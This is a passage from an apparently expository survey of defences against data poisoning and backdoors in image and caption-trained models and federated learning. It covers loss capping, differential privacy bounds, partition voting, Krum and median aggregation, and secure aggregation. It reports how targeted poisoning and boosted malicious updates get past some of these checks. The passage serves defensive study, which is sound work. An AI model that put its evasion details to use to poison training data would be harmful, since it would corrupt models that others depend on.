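Defences for models that learn from captions have been tested more directly, against wrong captions attached to single target pictures. The recaptioning method of Zhang and colleagues cut the attack's success rate to between 0% and 6%. Average accuracy without labelled examples, over ten image collections, was 13.1%, compared with 10.4% after ordinary training. Both figures are low because the models trained on only a million picture-caption pairs. RoCLIP, an earlier method that compares each picture and caption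 only as a whole, still let 38% to 56% of the attacks succeed, and average accuracy fell to 9.3%. The recaptioning method needs extra computation.

### Changes to the training

Chen and colleagues' attack on VGG-Face also tested clean pretraining as a defence, because only the last layer was trained on suspect data. The defence did not reduce accuracy on clean images, but five near-copies were still enough for the attack to work. In one test, the attack was even more effective on VGG-Face than on DeepID. With a friend's reading glasses as the trigger, it worked every time on VGG-Face with 20 poisoned images, but not every time on DeepID, even with 200.

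Tramèr and colleagues tested a cap on each example's loss against mislabelled copies of single targets. When the network gives a poisoned copy's wrong label a probability of 1%, the copy's loss is 4.6. A cap of 1 scales this loss down, which reduces the copy's effect on the weights to about 22% of its uncapped size. Once the network gives the wrong label a probability of 37%, the loss has fallen to 1 and the cap no longer applies. The cap should therefore slow the attack without stopping it.

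The measurements agree with this. The cap made it much harder to tell whether the correctly labelled picture was in the training set, which was the purpose of the test, but mislabelled copies still pushed confidence in the true label very low. The cap may even help an attacker who wants a misclassification, because it also limits the push from a correct copy that the mislabelled ones outnumber. With 16 mislabelled copies and one correct copy, a network that memorises gives the true label a probability of 6%. The correct copy then has a loss of 2.8, so the cap cuts its push to about a third, while the mislabelled copies have a loss of only 0.06 and are unaffected by the cap.

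Tramèr and colleagues also tried a cap of 0.001, which restrains almost every picture. Accuracy fell from 91% to 87%.

#### Differential privacy

Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on the influence of any one example. The training has to include random noise, and the limit applies to the probabilities of different outcomes. Changing one example may multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, where a smaller ε means stricter privacy. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, obtain a limit for several poisoned examples by applying this rule once for each. For m copies of the sandal, it gives

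P(wrong answer with copies) ≤ e^(mε) × P(wrong answer without copies)

Similarly, the chance of a correct answer can't fall below e^(−mε) times its original value. Suppose a network trained without poison has a 2% chance of getting the sandal wrong. The table shows the highest chance of error that the two limits together allow when the network is trained with poison.

| Mislabelled copies | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 |
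|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2% | 5.4% |
| 5 | 3.3% | 99.3% |
| 20 | 14.8% | almost 100% |
| 50 | 99.3% | almost 100% |

Under differential privacy with ε = 0.1, five copies can have almost no effect, regardless of the network or how long it trains. With ε = 1, the guarantee gives almost no protection against five copies, though the attack could still fail for other reasons. The guarantee depends on the number of copies, not their share of the data. A weaker version of differential privacy, common for neural networks, also allows a small extra probability δ for each changed example.

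Ma and colleagues attacked two simple kinds of differentially private learner by altering existing examples. The attacks worked once the researchers altered enough examples, although the learners resisted better than the theory guarantees. These experiments don't show how well differential privacy would defend against copies of one target. Tramèr and colleagues argue that differential privacy would stop their attack but did not test this. Neither group measured how much accuracy a deep network would lose at an ε small enough to give useful protection.

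#### Voting

Voting guarantees, for each input, that the prediction will withstand a certain number of added training examples. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, split the training set into k separate parts, train one network on each and let the networks vote. An added example ends up in only one part, so it can change only one vote. Suppose 250 networks vote on the sandal photograph, with 150 votes for "sandal", 60 for "sneaker" and the rest scattered. Each changed vote narrows the lead of 90 by at most two, so 45 added examples can at most produce a tie. In general, the guaranteed number is half the lead, rounded down, with a small correction for how the program breaks ties.

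The table shows how many changes to the training data Levine and Feizi could guarantee would not alter the model's prediction, for at least half of the test images. GTSRB is the traffic-sign dataset.

| Collection | Added or removed pictures | Changed labels |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | over 500 | over 600 |
| GTSRB | 20 | 176 |
| CIFAR-10 | 9 | over 300 |

The label figures come from a variant in which every network trains on all the pictures but uses only the labels from its own part. That variant assumes the attacker can't add pictures, so the figures for added pictures are the ones that apply to mislabelled copies. Nine is still useful for CIFAR-10, where four or fewer copies were enough to mislead undefended networks on every target in Chaudhari and colleagues' experiments. The other half of the test images have a weaker guarantee or none, but the owner can calculate the guarantee for any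 given input.

Exact copies are even less effective against this defence than the guarantee suggests. Levine and Feizi assign each picture to a part by adding up its pixel values, so all exact copies land in the same part, and a thousand of them would corrupt only one vote. The guarantee also has to cover near-copies, which have different sums and can spread over many parts.

The guarantee covers any examples an attacker might add, so Levine and Feizi did not need to simulate an attack. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), it also covers backdoors, provided the trigger doesn't already fool networks trained on clean data.

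Splitting the training data lowers accuracy because each network learns from so little of it. With 50 parts, each network trains on only 1,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 pictures. Using more parts gives more votes but makes each network less accurate. On MNIST, an easy task, the variant for changed labels kept an accuracy of over 93%.

With better data augmentation, Wang and colleagues' networks matched the accuracy of Levine and Feizi's using half as much data each on CIFAR-10, and a quarter to a third as much on traffic signs. They could therefore split the training data into more parts. At similar accuracy, this roughly doubled the number of poisoned examples the defence is guaranteed to withstand on CIFAR-10, and more than tripled it on traffic signs. If their Lethal Dose Conjecture is true, voting with the most data-efficient networks comes within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

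### Checks on the updates

A federated server can compare participants' updates, though it can't sort their data into parts. Bhagoji and colleagues describe two ways to do this. The server can add one participant's update to the global model and check whether accuracy on test pictures is much lower than with everyone else's updates. It can also measure how far each update is from the others. Both checks could detect their simplest boosted attack. A version that also trained on ordinary pictures passed the accuracy check, which allowed a difference of 10 percentage points, in 10 of 15 rounds. A further refinement passed in almost all rounds.

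They did not apply these checks to a participant that trains normally on mislabelled copies. The accuracy check would probably miss such a participant, because it also learns from its 6,000 correctly labelled pictures, and getting one sandal wrong hardly affects accuracy.

Robust averaging replaces the server's ordinary average with a rule that should limit the damage from a few bad updates. Krum, one such rule, adds up the distances from each update to its nearest neighbours and uses only the update with the smallest total. With ten participants, one of them assumed malicious, it counts the seven nearest. In Bhagoji and colleagues' test, Krum picked the malicious update in 26 of 40 rounds, and the global model learned the wrong answer for the target. The attacker needed to multiply the malicious part by only two, because Krum doesn't average the update it picks with the others.

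For the same reason, Krum might make mislabelled copies more dangerous. In the invented score example, one poisoned participant out of ten raises the sandal's score from −5 to −4 under ordinary averaging. If Krum picked that participant's update, the score would rise to +5. Honest training could reverse this in a later round, but until then the global model would be the poisoned one. Bhagoji and colleagues did not test Krum against mislabelled copies.

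Another rule takes the median of the participants' values for each weight separately. The attack needed no boosting against this rule, and the global model gave the wrong answer with a confidence close to 0.9 in 11 of 14 rounds. The model's general accuracy remained good. With Krum, general accuracy also remained good when the attacker trained on ordinary pictures as well, but the simpler attack resulted in a poor model.

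The designers of these rules wanted to stop attackers from ruining the whole model, and an attack that makes it misclassify one photograph doesn't do that. The mathematical guarantees also hold only under conditions that neural networks generally don't meet. Bhagoji and colleagues' results show that robust averaging can fail against a manipulated update aimed at a single input, but they don't show how it performs against mislabelled copies alone, or how much it reduces accuracy when nobody attacks.

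### Hidden updates

Some federated systems prevent the server from checking individual updates, because an update can reveal something about the data behind it. They use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the sum of the updates. Suppose two participants want to report the numbers 3 and 5. They secretly agree on a random number, say 40, which the first adds and the second subtracts. The server receives 43 and −35, which add up to 8, but it can't work out either original number.

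A server that sees only the total can't run Krum, take a median or test one participant's update for accuracy. Its operator has to decide how much privacy or inspection to give up, or find a check that works on hidden values.

Tramèr and colleagues raise a related objection to secure multiparty computation, which lets several parties train a model together without showing each other their data. A malicious party can follow the protocol exactly and still supply harmful data, which the others cannot see. This poisoning can weaken the privacy that the protocol is meant to protect. They simulated two parties with equal amounts of CIFAR-10 data, one of which gave all its pictures the same label. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, that party could then identify 16% of the other's training pictures, up from 9% without poisoning.

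With secure aggregation, the server can still test the combined model, but its overall accuracy would not reveal a single misclassified sandal.
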